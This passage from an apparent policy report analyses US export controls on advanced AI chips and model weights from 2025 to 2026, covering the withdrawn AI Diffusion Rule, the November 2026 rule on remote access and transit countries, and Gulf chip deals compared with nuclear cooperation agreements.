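- the American government's highest security standard for unclassified cloud services, with a yearly outside audit
- windowless server rooms, with constant patrols or an alarm system that brought guards within 15 minutes
- secure shipping, and an inventory of chips sent to BIS twice a year
- background checks on staff, excluding people who had worked for the Chinese government or military
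- no reliance on advanced chips or networking equipment from Chinese companies

Applicants for national approval also had to explain how they would prove that the chips had stayed in the country. The rule suggested timing signals between the chips and nearby secure servers. Since no signal travels faster than light, a reply that arrives within one millisecond must come from a chip less than 150 kilometres away.

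### The control on model weights

A model's weights are the numbers set during training. Anyone who copies them can run the model without paying to train it, so controlling chips alone would not stop a finished model from reaching an embargoed country. The rule required a licence to export the weights of closed models (those with unpublished weights) trained with at least 10^26 FLOP. By default, BIS would refuse licences for recipients based outside the United States and the 18 allies.

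The threshold could also rise. A closed model was exempt if its training had used less computing power than a developer would need to match the best published model, so each advance in open models would have exempted more closed ones. Chinese developers publish many of the strongest open models, so they could have loosened this American control by releasing better ones.

The control also applied to models trained abroad on chips subject to American export law. A French company that trained a large closed model on Nvidia chips in Paris would have needed BIS's permission to send the weights to a Polish customer.

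### Comparison with nuclear safeguards

Some of the conditions resembled those that nuclear suppliers impose. Buyers made formal promises, some needed their government's backing, and BIS could inspect records on site and withdraw approval. But most of the conditions protected chips and model weights from theft, smuggling and Chinese influence. None required a developer to test a model for dangerous abilities or show inspectors what it was training.

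One condition required approved operators to get BIS's permission before training a model covered by the weights control if the training took place, or the customer was based, outside the United States and the 18 allies. They could still fine-tune such a model with up to a quarter of its original training computation and run models for customers. A separate condition barred them from supporting censorship, unlawful surveillance and other human rights abuses.

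The training limit resembles the nuclear suppliers' restrictions on enrichment technology, because it kept the most sensitive activity in a small group of trusted countries. It did not slow that activity within the group, where a company in California or London could still train a model of any size.

Full-scope safeguards cover all the nuclear material in a country, whereas these conditions applied only to approved operators and their parent companies and subsidiaries. The rule set no such training limit for a Polish company buying under an ordinary licence, although BIS could have added one to the licence. If that company had obtained the whole national allowance of 50,000 H100s and run them for 100 days at 30 per cent of their theoretical speed, it would have completed about 1.3 × 10^26 FLOP, enough to train a model above the rule's starting threshold. It could have kept the model but would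 have needed permission to send the weights abroad.

### Objections and the case for the rule

Seventeen of the EU's 27 members were in the middle group. On the day BIS announced the rule, two members of the European Commission objected that the EU was an economic opportunity for the United States and not a security risk. The rule also restricted trade within the EU's single market, since a German company that had bought chips under the exemption could not freely resell them to a Polish one.

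Nvidia argued that the rule would weaken American competitiveness without making the country safer. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, accepted the security standards but asked the new administration to remove the caps, which he feared would send customers to China. Smith's position matters for any future agreement because it suggests that a large cloud company can accept costly conditions more readily than a limit on how much it may build.

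CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework* also argues that, by exempting published weights, the rule gave middle-group countries a reason to rely on open models, and that China could present itself as the main provider of such models. This is more convincing than the warning about chips, because Huawei had few chips to spare for export, while any country could have downloaded a Chinese model immediately.

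BIS defends the rule at the start of its text, which is reproduced in FR Tracker's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025). Government experts had concluded that advanced AI could help people without specialist training develop weapons of mass destruction, and could support cyberattacks and mass surveillance. They also expected large benefits if vetted organisations used it under secure conditions. BIS therefore wanted chips to spread, but through operators it could check. It also argued that a three-year plan would make its policy more predictable for industry. Others pointed out that most of the world's AI data-centre capacity was already in the United States and the exempt countries, so the caps would affect few countries in practice. CSIS rejects that argument, and it does little to reassure a government that hopes to build an AI industry it does not yet have.

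### Withdrawal and what remains

In May 2025 BIS announced that it would rescind the rule and told its officials not to enforce it. According to Kharon, BIS now held that the rule would have "stifled American innovation" and damaged relations with dozens of countries by giving them "second-tier status". President Trump was visiting the Gulf that week, and his administration later negotiated separate chip deals with the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia.

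BIS did not change the regulations themselves for another eighteen months. Baker McKenzie's *BIS Begins Rescinding AI Diffusion Rule and Issues Guidance on Huawei ICs* noted soon after the announcement that the text was unchanged, and eCFR's *§ 740.27 License Exception Artificial Intelligence Authorization (AIA)* shows that the exemption for allies remained in August 2026. Exporters therefore faced a written licence requirement that the government had promised not to enforce. BIS had also set up a public dashboard to track how much of its cap each country had used, but last updated it on 15 January 2025, the day the rule appeared in the Federal Register.

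BIS formally repealed most of the rule on 19 November 2026. The repealed parts include the worldwide licence requirement, the national caps, the exemptions for allies and small orders, the data-centre approvals and the control on model weights (Gayed, 2026, *Commerce Repealed the AI Diffusion Rule (91 FR 74970)*). The document that repealed them also introduced new controls on rented computing and on exports to five countries.

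Two parts of the rule survive, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC Design* (2026). One is an exemption that lets chips move between countries for design, manufacture and storage. The other is the worldwide reach of the foreign direct product rule, which BIS extended in January 2025 to advanced chips going to any country. An advanced chip that TSMC makes in Taiwan for a customer in Brazil can therefore still fall under American export law. A future administration that wanted to restore a worldwide system would need this second part most, because it could then add licence requirements without first claiming jurisdiction over the chips.

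### Why one supplier could write the rule but did not keep it

The United States could write the rule without the agreement of the Netherlands, South Korea or Taiwan because it already claimed legal authority over nearly all advanced AI chips, and no foreign supplier was ready to replace them. BIS put the rule into effect without waiting for public comments. The Federal Register (2025) records 67 comments. The comment period ran until mid-May, by which time a different administration had decided to drop the rule.

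The rule was also easy to abandon because the United States had acted alone. No other government had a vote on the Diffusion Rule or a duty to apply it, whereas the Nuclear Suppliers Group can change its conditions of sale only by consensus. Few governments had much reason to defend the rule either, since the 18 allies could buy chips with or without it and the capped countries gained from its repeal.

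Within the United States, identifiable companies stood to lose sales, while the benefit was a lower risk of later misuse. Those companies would also have lobbied against a system agreed with other suppliers, and the negotiations would probably have produced weaker conditions or taken years. But to end the system, a new president would have had to break a promise to the other suppliers, who would have had their own reasons to object if they had already turned customers away.

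## The November 2026 rule on rented computing and transit countries

Until November 2026, a Chinese company that could not legally buy Nvidia's best chips could rent them in another country. BIS closed much of this gap with a rule on remote access, which means using chips in a foreign data centre over a network. The rule also required exporters to get a licence before sending advanced AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, which BIS regards as likely transit countries for China. None of the five makes such chips or has another supplier ready, so the rule is a test of whether controlling supply works on smaller countries, as the earlier restrictions were for China.

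### How renting avoided the chip controls

Suppose a developer in Hangzhou wanted 10,000 H100s in 2025. An exporter would have needed a licence to send them to China, and BIS would have refused it. But a Malaysian-owned company could have bought the same chips without a licence, installed them in Malaysia and rented them to the developer. The developer's engineers could then have logged in from China, trained a model and downloaded it.

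This was legal because American export law covers goods, software and technology, and BIS had decided that selling computing power was not an export of any of them. The law firm Wiley, in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, traces this position to an advisory opinion of January 2009, which BIS reaffirmed in 2014. BIS likewise considered that a foreigner who used a program on an American server without downloading it had not received an export.

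For a government that wants to keep control, the advantage of renting out chips over selling them is that an operator can cut off a tenant in minutes, while a sold chip can't be taken back. A state that joined an AI agreement and rented all its advanced computing could not build up capacity and then leave with the hardware. However, the supplier's government would have to know who the tenants were and be able to make the operator cut them off, and American export law gave BIS little power to do either.

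### Earlier attempts to close the gap

In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed that American cloud companies verify the identity of their foreign customers, as banks do, and report any that trained large AI models with dangerous cyber abilities. The proposal would also have required them to make their foreign resellers run the same checks. It would not have covered a data centre that a Malaysian company owned and ran itself. The department had not finalised the proposal when the administration changed a year later.

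The AI Diffusion Rule addressed rented computing through its control on model weights. Trade Compliance Resource Hub's *U.S. Tightens Controls on Advanced Computing Chips and Global AI Diffusion* (2025) explains that a cloud provider could be liable for aiding a violation if a customer trained a controlled model and exported it without a licence. BIS therefore expected providers to ask customers about their plans. When BIS stopped enforcing the rule in May 2025, it warned providers about customers who trained models for Chinese military intelligence or weapons programmes, but ordinary commercial rental remained legal. The January 2026 rule on H200 sales required Chinese buyers to screen their remote users, but it did not address data centres elsewhere that served Chinese companies.

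The House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act in September 2024 and a new version in January 2026. The bill would let BIS regulate remote use directly, without having to attach conditions to a sale or transfer of hardware. The Senate did not pass the first version, and Nanos and colleagues still listed the bill among coming legislation in December 2026.

### The May 2026 guidance

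Chinese companies could also try to buy chips through subsidiaries abroad. BIS had required a licence for this since November 2023, whatever country the subsidiary was in. The Diffusion Rule then moved the requirement to another part of the regulations. When BIS announced that it would not enforce the Diffusion Rule, exporters asked whether the older requirement had lapsed too.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), issued on 31 May, confirms that exporters need a licence if the buyer or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. Genuine data-centre operators that already had the chips could keep using and servicing them until further notice.

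An exporter therefore needed a licence to sell chips to a Chinese company's Singaporean subsidiary, but not to sell them to a Singaporean-owned company that rented every chip to the same Chinese company. This gave Chinese developers an obvious reason to rent chips instead of buying them.

### Who now needs a licence

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announced the rule on 16 November 2026, and it took effect three days later. According to the bureau's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote the rule and directed BIS to issue it. In *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026), a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations said he had never seen a BIS rule that BIS had not written.

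The rule, published by the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) as *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), applies to chips on their way to a data centre. An exporter needs a licence if it knows that a data centre outside the United States will use the chips to give a company from China, Macau or another embargoed country access to a large amount of computing power. A company is covered if it or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in one of these countries, so a Chinese developer cannot avoid the control by renting through its Irish subsidiary. BIS will judge applications case by case, without a presumption of refusal.

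The control also applies to chips after their first sale. If a Norwegian operator buys H100s for European customers and takes on a large Chinese tenant a year later, it needs an American licence even though no chip has moved. Morrison Foerster point out that this applies even if the operator had no part in the original export, and that the chips remain under American jurisdiction when installed in a foreign-made server. This goes further than the usual re-export licence, because BIS is regulating what a foreign company does in its own country with equipment it already owns.

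Operators that already had large Chinese tenants must obtain a licence within 90 days of 19 November, by 17 February 2027, to keep serving them. The stated penalty for missing the deadline is "future export restrictions", so an operator would lose access to new chips, but the chips it already owned would keep running. BIS probably could not safely go further, because these operators bought their chips when its own published opinions allowed the rental. Morrison Foerster calls BIS's claims about the legality of some past rentals contestable.

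### The threshold in chips

The rule applies when the chips' combined TPP exceeds 12 million. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the limit is roughly 760 H100s. Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips score about 40,000 each, so 300 of them reach it. Four racks of 72 Blackwells would stay just below the limit, and a fifth would exceed it.

That is small by the standards of AI training. If 760 H100s spent 100 days on one run at 30 per cent of their theoretical speed, they would complete about 2 × 10^24 FLOP, a fiftieth of the 10^26 FLOP at which the Diffusion Rule's control on model weights began. At the same speed, they would need about 14 years to reach that threshold.

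A customer might try to stay below the threshold by dividing its order, so BIS adds together "linked data centers", which share work and data over a network as if they were one facility. Two linked sites that each rented 400 H100s to a Chinese company would together exceed the limit. To rent 50,000 H100s without crossing it, a developer would need about 66 unconnected operators, and BIS could count them as linked if the developer connected them to train one large model. Other work is much easier to divide, because separate sites can answer different users' questions, or produce text for a later model to learn from, without exchanging much data. The threshold therefore restricts training more effectively than it restricts running finished models.

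BIS also exempted commercial recommender systems, the software that chooses which videos or products to show a user, because it does not think they pose the same threat to national security. This exemption could be large. ByteDance, TikTok's Chinese parent, runs some of the world's biggest recommender systems and also develops leading language models, and the two kinds of system can use the same chips. An operator would therefore have to know both who its tenant was and what the tenant was running.

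### What operators have to find out

Chip exporters, data centres and foreign chip factories must investigate their customers, including any direct or indirect ownership or control by people in the embargoed countries. They cannot protect themselves by asking no questions, because American export regulations define "knowledge" to include awareness that something is highly probable, and officials can infer that awareness from deliberate avoidance of the facts.

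The duties for factories address another way around the controls: a company could design its own chip and have TSMC make it instead of buying one from Nvidia. Factories and packaging firms must already presume that an advanced processor is an AI chip unless they can show otherwise. The November rule gives them fewer ways to show that it isn't one if the designer is based in a country where AI chips need a licence, such as Singapore or Malaysia.

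### The five transit countries

Exporters now need a licence to send advanced AI chips to most customers in Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, including those with no link to China. BIS justifies this by citing a "higher-than-normal risk of diversion". The commerce secretary can add countries after consulting the secretary of state or the national security adviser. According to Morrison Foerster, the rule also restored older licence requirements for several dozen other countries, including much of the Middle East and Central Asia.

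Suspected smuggling cases and trade statistics had already drawn attention to the four Southeast Asian countries. Brazil's inclusion is harder to explain. The Brazilian Report's *Washington makes Brazil ask permission for AI chips* (2026) notes that BIS gave no specific reason and suggests that the most likely one is a very large data centre under construction at the north-eastern port of Pecém, which TikTok plans to use.

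Companies headquartered in the United States do not need the new licence for the five countries if the exporters file reports, monthly according to Stan. The exemption favours American cloud companies over local ones, as the Diffusion Rule's approvals did.

| Arrangement | Before 19 November 2026 | Since then |
|---|---|---|
| A Chinese company's Malaysian subsidiary buys H100s | Licence needed | Licence needed |
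| A Malaysian company buys H100s for local customers | No licence | Licence needed |
| An American cloud company buys H100s for local customers in Malaysia | No licence | No licence, but regular reports |
| A Norwegian company rents 1,000 H100s to a Chinese AI developer | No licence | Licence needed |
| A Norwegian company rents 500 H100s to a Chinese AI developer | No licence | No licence |
| A Chinese company rents H100s inside the United States | No licence | No licence |

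Under the rule, foreign companies could lose access to American goods, and governments could face penalties too. BIS will watch for countries that "tolerate evasion", and the possible consequences for them include restrictions on their exports to the United States, tighter limits on chips and a lower standing in the American export-control system. A ban on chips would at least withhold the equipment that someone had misused, but import restrictions could hurt a country's clothing or electronics factories, so they are much harder to defend as a simple refusal to sell.

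### Halted shipments and frozen loans

The commercial effects became public within a week. On 26 November the Financial Times reported that Nvidia had told Dell and Supermicro, which build servers with its chips, to stop shipping those servers to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia. The two companies told customers there that their existing orders would not arrive. *Nvidia Halts AI Server Shipments to Four Southeast Asian Countries* (Faisal, 2026) says that the newspaper had three sources and that Nvidia declined to comment. Inquisitr's *Nvidia orders 4-country server shipment halt, Financial Times reports* (2026) adds that nobody outside the companies knew whether the halt was temporary. The reports did not mention a halt for Brazil.

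Banks also suspended $500 million of credit for a project linked to ByteDance, according to Radar Digital's *Nvidia suspends server shipments to 4 countries, FT says* (2026). By 4 December, according to Nanos and colleagues, operators with Chinese tenants were trying to sell their Nvidia chips, and banks had put loans for related projects on hold.

Almost all of this evidence goes back to one Financial Times story, so repetition by other outlets adds little support. None of the outlets names a project that its owners have cancelled outright. But the story is consistent with the incentives the rule creates, and Nvidia, Dell and Supermicro would have had good reason to deny it if it were false.

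Operators that want to sell their chips may find it difficult, because the new licence requirement covers transfers within the five countries as well as shipments to them. A Malaysian operator needs BIS's permission to sell its chips to another Malaysian company, but can sell them to an American company under the exemption. The rule may therefore move some of the region's computing power into American ownership, at prices that favour the buyer.

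### Why companies stopped before anyone was punished

Exporters had almost no time to adjust. Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, reports that BIS used a 2018 law to issue the rule without first asking for comments. It will accept comments until 19 January 2027. Existing operators had 90 days, but from 19 November a company needed a licence to ship a new order to Malaysia. Certain goods already on their way had a 30-day allowance. Shipping without a licence is itself an offence, and a wilful violation can lead to 20 years in prison. It was therefore much safer for Nvidia to halt every order than to guess which ones were lawful.

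A data-centre executive told the Financial Times that companies also had no guidance on how to apply for permission, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Nvidia pauses server shipments to four Southeast Asian countries* (2026). This may be partly because the officials who wrote the rule were not the ones who would process the applications.

Lenders could see two risks on the day of the announcement, before BIS had refused any licences. A bank that finances a data centre for a large Chinese tenant relies on that tenant's rent to repay the loan, and after February the operator might have to turn the tenant away. The chips would also be worth less as security for the loan if their owner needed permission to sell them.

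The need to keep buying new chips gave operators another reason to obey. Nvidia brings out a faster chip almost every year, and an operator that could not buy the next one would soon lose customers to competitors that could. Losing access to new chips could therefore cost an operator more than a fine.

Nvidia had its own reasons for caution. It was already under scrutiny over Megaspeed, and Jensen Huang had resigned as chief executive the week before amid questions about his ties to a former Megaspeed executive. By early December he had returned and had faced questions in Congress. Nvidia also has a very large business in the region. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Holds Server Orders in Four Southeast Asian Markets* (2026) reports that Nvidia recorded $104 billion in revenue through its Singapore subsidiary in 2025, 72 per cent more than the year before. That figure overstates what was at stake in Singapore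 itself, because many customers use Singapore for invoicing but take delivery elsewhere.

### What the reaction shows about smaller countries

In about a week, the United States stopped most new supplies of AI servers to four countries with nearly 400 million people, without their governments' consent and apparently without punishing anyone. It could do so because all four depended on the same supplier and had no alternative, since Huawei had shelved its plans to sell AI chips abroad two months earlier. China, by contrast, had its own chip industry and enough money to sustain a large smuggling trade. Cutting off a holdout that has no chip industry therefore looks feasible and fast.

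The sudden halt is weaker evidence of how a lasting control would work. Confusion may have caused it as much as the rule's requirements did, and deliveries could resume once BIS starts granting licences. The rule was also aimed mainly at Chinese access to chips already running in these countries, and that access could continue until February or perhaps longer. If Grunewald is right that smuggled and remotely used chips make up almost half of China's AI compute, Chinese developers would lose much of their compute under strict enforcement. A better test will come when existing operators have to choose between keeping their Chinese tenants and getting new chips.

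There is also no evidence yet that control of supply can make a government change its laws or join an agreement. Under the rule, the five governments are expected not to tolerate evasion, which is much less than an AI treaty would require, and they have had only a few weeks to respond. They also have more to offer in return than a small country without data centres would. CNA's *Why is the US targeting Southeast Asia* (2026) reports that the region's data-centre industry was booming and that American companies had invested heavily in it.

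### Shell companies

A Chinese developer can rent chips through a company that appears to have no connection with China. Suppose it pays a consultant in Japan to set up a company, which rents 2,000 H100s from a reseller in Thailand, which rents them from a data centre in Malaysia. The Malaysian operator sees a Thai customer. The rule covers indirect access and indirect ownership, so the arrangement would be illegal without a licence, but the operator might never find out about the developer. The chips would stay in Malaysia, so the developer, unlike a smuggler, would not need false customs papers or a freight forwarder, and there would be no chips to find in China.

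Large rentals leave other traces. At $2 an hour per chip, 760 H100s would cost over $13 million a year, a surprising bill for an unknown company with no products. Payments and network traffic may also lead back to China. A conscientious operator could catch many of these customers, but one short of customers would have a strong incentive to accept a plausible story.

### Data centres inside the United States

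Nanos and colleagues point out that Chinese companies can legally build data centres in the United States and use them from abroad. The November rule regulates exports, so it does not cover chips that stay in the United States. A Chinese developer that loses access to rented chips in Malaysia could look for replacements in Virginia or Texas, though it would need a willing landlord and enough electricity.

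The risks are different inside the United States, so this is less absurd than it looks for a rule meant to keep China from using American chips. American authorities can search a data center in Texas with a warrant, demand its customer records and order it to shut down, all without another government's consent. But American cloud companies have no general duty to find out who their foreign customers are. The identity checks that the Commerce Department proposed in 2024 would have filled part of this gap, and the Remote Access Security Act could fill more of it.

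### BIS's capacity to inspect

BIS has few people to check on foreign operators. In 2025 it had one export control officer for all of Southeast Asia and Australia, and each visit needed the host government's cooperation. Worldwide, it completes little more than a thousand checks a year, covering goods of every kind.

Visits also reveal less about rented computing than about smuggled chips. An inspector can count the chips in a hall and compare their serial numbers with export records, but the chips look the same whether a Malaysian bank or a Chinese developer is using them. To find out who is using them, the inspector would need the operator's contracts, payment records and network logs, and enough time to trace the companies named in them. Even counting the chips can be difficult, as Nvidia found when it checked on Megaspeed.

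BIS therefore has to rely mainly on operators to police their tenants and on Nvidia to police the operators. This is cheap and can work quickly, as the November halt showed. It works best on companies that expect to keep buying from Nvidia for years, and less well on a front company that plans to rent for six months and then disappear, because that company has no future supply to lose.

### The June 2026 order on Anthropic's models

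The United States used export controls on access to AI models five months before it used them on rented chips. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department made Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which became available again on 1 July. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, published by Lawfare in October 2026, argues that the government had in practice created a licensing system. An executive order of the same month had disclaimed any licensing requirement and called only for a voluntary framework, under which developers would give the government access to top models up to 30 days before release.

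The order is hard to reconcile with BIS's old view that a foreigner who uses software on an American server receives no export. If access to a model can be an export, BIS could in principle regulate a question that someone in Jakarta types into a chatbot in California. Controlling access would be far more precise than stopping chip shipments, because the developer could refuse one customer, one country or one kind of use, and restore access just as quickly.

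A model that stays on its developer's servers is also easier to control than a chip, because inspectors don't have to search warehouses for it and resellers can't smuggle it to China. But a foreign customer could still sign up through a front company, and a thief who copied the weights could run the model without the developer. Many customers could also switch to models with published weights, which no government can withdraw.

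Withholding a model would mainly hurt states that use advanced AI without developing it. A government whose hospitals, banks and programmers depend on an American model could have a serious reason to accept an agreement's terms rather than lose access. But a holdout training its own frontier model would lose only a convenient tool, because it would still have the chips to finish the training.

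## Gulf deals that tie chips to safeguards

The United Arab Emirates (UAE) and Saudi Arabia have accepted American conditions in return for advanced AI chips. Both have money and energy but no chip industry, and unlike Malaysia and Thailand, they negotiated with the United States instead of having a rule imposed on them. Their deals are therefore the best evidence so far on whether access to chips can secure a government's consent. The main buyers are G42, an Emirati AI company, and Humain, which belongs to Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund. Both companies gave up Chinese suppliers and agreed to American security rules, but neither is known to have accepted any limit on the models it trains.

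### Microsoft's investment in G42

G42 used to work closely with Chinese companies, including Huawei, which worried American officials because the UAE's national security adviser oversees G42. In late 2023 G42 announced that it was cutting ties with Chinese technology firms and selling its investments in China (Middle East AI News, *Microsoft's $1.5 billion investment a pivotal moment for G42*). The following April, Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42, and Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, joined G42's board (Associated Press, *Microsoft invests $1.5 billion in Emirati AI company G42*, 2024).

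The investment came with an "Intergovernmental Assurance Agreement", which despite its name is a contract between Microsoft and G42. Microsoft (2024) calls it binding and says the companies worked it out in close consultation with both governments. The agreement covers trade and security law and the responsible development of AI, but the companies have not published the text. Microsoft told Reuters in May 2024 that it could seek damages through arbitration in London if G42 broke its promises. It could then pursue G42's assets in other countries without relying on Emirati courts.

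G42 gave up its Chinese partners before most of the chips arrived, so the prospect of supply was enough to change its behaviour. This is the clearest case of a chip control working as an inducement. However, a company can change suppliers more easily than a government can give up a programme it considers vital.

Microsoft plans to spend $15.2 billion in the UAE between 2023 and 2029. It obtained licences under President Biden to bring in chips equivalent to 21,500 of Nvidia's older A100s, and in September 2025 the Trump administration let it ship the equivalent of 60,400 more. Microsoft operates these chips itself, so the American government can hold an American company responsible for them.

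### The Abu Dhabi campus and the first licences

During President Trump's visit in May 2025, the UAE announced a 5-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi. It would be the largest outside the United States and would need almost as much electricity as the UAE's four nuclear reactors can produce (Hancock, 2026, *Gulf’s $AI Ambitions at Risk*). The first large part is Stargate UAE, a 1-gigawatt cluster that G42 is building for OpenAI with Oracle, Cisco, Nvidia and SoftBank (G42, 2025).

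Reuters reported that month that the United States might let the UAE import 500,000 of Nvidia's best chips a year, with a fifth going to G42 and the rest to American companies. The first licence for G42 was much smaller. On 19 November 2025 the U.S. Department of Commerce allowed G42 and Humain to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 GB300s each, according to its *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports*. The GB300 is a Blackwell chip with about 2.5 times the computing power of an H100, so each company could buy slightly more computing power than Huawei's whole Horinger site has.

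These quantities fell far short of the companies' plans. At 1.8 kilowatts per chip, 35,000 Blackwells need about 63 megawatts, less than a third of Stargate UAE's 200-megawatt first phase. Earlier the same day, Humain had said it planned to buy 600,000 Nvidia chips, about 17 times as many as its licence covered. Small first licences let the American government see how the companies behaved before it approved more.

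### The July 2026 rule and the war with Iran

The UAE obtained much better terms after the United States and Israel went to war with Iran in February 2026. The Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026) contains the new rule, which took effect on 10 July. In it, BIS credits the UAE with a "key role" in the American military campaign. Exporters no longer need a licence to send advanced AI chips to these recipients in the UAE:

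- government agencies, including the armed forces
- G42 and its subsidiary Core42
- Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI, with their subsidiaries

The rule sets no limit on the number of chips. Other companies can apply to join the list, and the commerce secretary must decide within 30 days. The system resembles BIS's validated end-user programme. Saudi Arabia did not get this treatment, so exporters still need licences to send chips there.

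G42 and Core42 will lose their approval on 6 April 2027 unless they become American companies or BIS approves them again. The rule does not define what becoming an American company would involve. If they moved their headquarters and parent company to the United States, American courts could reach their owners and managers far more easily, although the chips would stay in Abu Dhabi.

BIS also said it would look favourably on licence applications involving MGX, an investment firm backed by the Emirati state. MGX had made a $2 billion investment using a digital currency issued by a company linked to President Trump's family. *Trump admin export rule benefits UAE firm MGX* (2026) reports that Senator Elizabeth Warren attacked the decision and called for the commerce secretary to testify. Even if the currency deal did not influence BIS, it gives other governments reason to doubt that the United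 States grants access to chips for good security alone.

The UAE's help with Iran raises a similar problem for using chips to enforce an AI agreement. The UAE got easier access to chips partly because it is a military ally, so other buyers could conclude that being useful to Washington matters more than how they develop AI.

### Deliveries and construction by December 2026

The war does not seem to have stopped the projects. *AI plans 'have not changed' in Middle East despite Iran conflict* (Combs, 2026) reported in October that Nvidia remained committed to the region. But the first 200 megawatts of Stargate UAE were close to missing their 2026 start date. *G42 Chief Says UAE Aims to Export AI Services* (EconoTimes, 2026) still listed them as expected to start operating that year, and on 17 November *Abu Dhabi's 1 GW AI Campus Needs More Power* (IT Business Net, 2026) described them as "supposed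 to be live this year".

Smaller projects have moved faster. In August, CairoScene's *Abu Dhabi's Aleria Deploys 16,000 Nvidia Chips to Boost Sovereign AI* (2026) reported that Aleria, another Abu Dhabi company, had deployed 16,000 Nvidia chips. Later that month, TradeArabia's *AMD, Cisco and HUMAIN expand Saudi AI infrastructure* (2026) reported that Humain's customers were already using AMD chips in Saudi Arabia.

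In October Humain and Nvidia announced plans for about 27,000 more chips and up to 84 megawatts of capacity, starting in the last quarter of 2026. An unnamed American customer will use 50 of those megawatts, according to The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (2026). Humain also plans a 500-megawatt data centre with Elon Musk's xAI. The two governments have apparently not published how many of the chips licensed in November 2025 have arrived.

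Qatar then made a similar deal. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Commerce Department Announces SI Partnership Deal with Qatar* (2026), issued a week after BIS announced its rule on rented computing, promises up to 300,000 advanced chips through 2028. QAI, a Qatari national company, can receive 100,000 of them, and American companies will operate data centres with the other 200,000.

### What the buyers accepted

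Most of the detailed conditions are secret. In November 2025 the Commerce Department announced "rigorous security and reporting requirements" for G42 and Humain while BIS was still discussing them with the companies. Hawkins reports in *US approves sale of 35,000 AI chips to UAE's G42, Saudis' Humain* that people familiar with the approvals declined to describe the security conditions. The Qatar announcement is a little more specific, mentioning physical security, remote access and checks on customers' identities, and comparing these requirements with those in earlier deals in the region.

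| Condition | Published | Only reported, or unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese equipment | G42's announcement that it would cut ties | Humain's reported promise not to buy from Huawei; any ban written into the licences |
| Customers | A duty to check identities, in the Qatar deal | Which customers the UAE and Saudi deals exclude |
| Physical and network security | That requirements exist | The standards themselves |
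| Reporting | That G42 and Humain must report | What they report and how often |
| American operators | Eight approved companies in the UAE; two-thirds of Qatar's chips | An 80 per cent American share in the UAE |
| Investment in the United States | The UAE's promise to fund American data centres at least as large as its own | Whether each licence requires matching investment |
| Training limits and safety tests | None | None known |

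The investment promise has little to do with security, but both governments treat it as part of the bargain. In *Statement by Ambassador Yousef Al Otaiba on U.S. Commerce Department Authorization*, Al Otaiba (2025), the UAE's ambassador in Washington, linked the November licences to Emirati investment in American data centres, energy and chip factories, which he called part of a long-term strategy. These investments also give the UAE influence, since American projects may come to depend on its money.

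The deals are a poor model for other suppliers because their terms are secret. The Netherlands or South Korea could not match the American terms without knowing them, and outsiders cannot tell whether a buyer has broken conditions they have not seen.

### Who checks, and what happens after a breach

BIS is responsible for monitoring the deals and has an export control officer in the UAE. It has few inspectors, so Nvidia and the American companies that run the data centres will probably do much of the daily checking. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment told Hancock that he expected Nvidia to monitor Gulf customers' use of its chips more closely after its chief executive's departure. The chief executive, Jensen Huang, has since returned. Microsoft also has its own contract with G42 to enforce.

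None of the announcements sets out penalties. Under general export law, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) could revoke a licence, fine a company or put it on the Entity List, a blacklist of foreign organisations that need permission to receive American goods. BIS can also lower the standing of a country that tolerates evasion of the November 2026 rule. That threat has probably mattered more to the UAE since July, when BIS moved it into a group of close allies with easier access to military and space equipment.

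The expiry date for G42's approval may be more useful than any of these penalties. If BIS were dissatisfied, it could let the approval lapse without accusing an ally of anything. A formal punishment would be much harder to impose, because the UAE is a military partner and, by BIS's figures, a source of over $1 trillion in investment in the United States.

### Comparison with civil nuclear agreements

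The United States has attached conditions to its nuclear exports for decades. Under Section 123 of its Atomic Energy Act, it must usually reach a formal agreement with a country before exporting reactors or fuel. A buyer without nuclear weapons must accept full-scope safeguards. It also needs American consent to pass on what it receives or to enrich or reprocess American-supplied material. Congress reviews the agreement and can block it.

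The UAE went further in its 2009 agreement by promising not to enrich or reprocess on its own territory. It also accepted the wider inspections of the IAEA's Additional Protocol. If the UAE breaks the promise, the United States can stop cooperating and ask for its material and equipment back. The UAE gave up little by making the promise, because it had no enrichment plant and could buy fuel abroad. That December, it ordered four South Korean reactors whose design relied partly on American technology.

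Saudi Arabia did not accept the same terms. The Trump administration sent the Saudi agreement to Congress on 24 August 2026. According to the Arms Control Association's *Why the U.S. Senate Should Reject the Proposed U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Cooperation Agreement* (2026), a separate safeguards agreement with the United States takes the place of the Additional Protocol. It strengthens inspection only at sites where the two countries work together, so inspectors could not use it to demand entry to a suspected secret plant elsewhere. The two governments will spend two years studying an enrichment plant in Saudi Arabia that the United States would build and operate.

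The association wants the Senate to reject the agreement, partly because Saudi Arabia has threatened to build nuclear weapons if Iran does. Nephew's *The Real U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Deal Is Better Than We Thought* (2026) is more favourable. An American-run plant would at least keep American staff on site, though Saudi Arabia could still learn from it. In *Congress and the U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Deal* (2026), AGSI expected the agreement to take effect in December.

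| | UAE nuclear agreement, 2009 | Saudi nuclear agreement, 2026 | Gulf chip deals |
|---|---|---|---|
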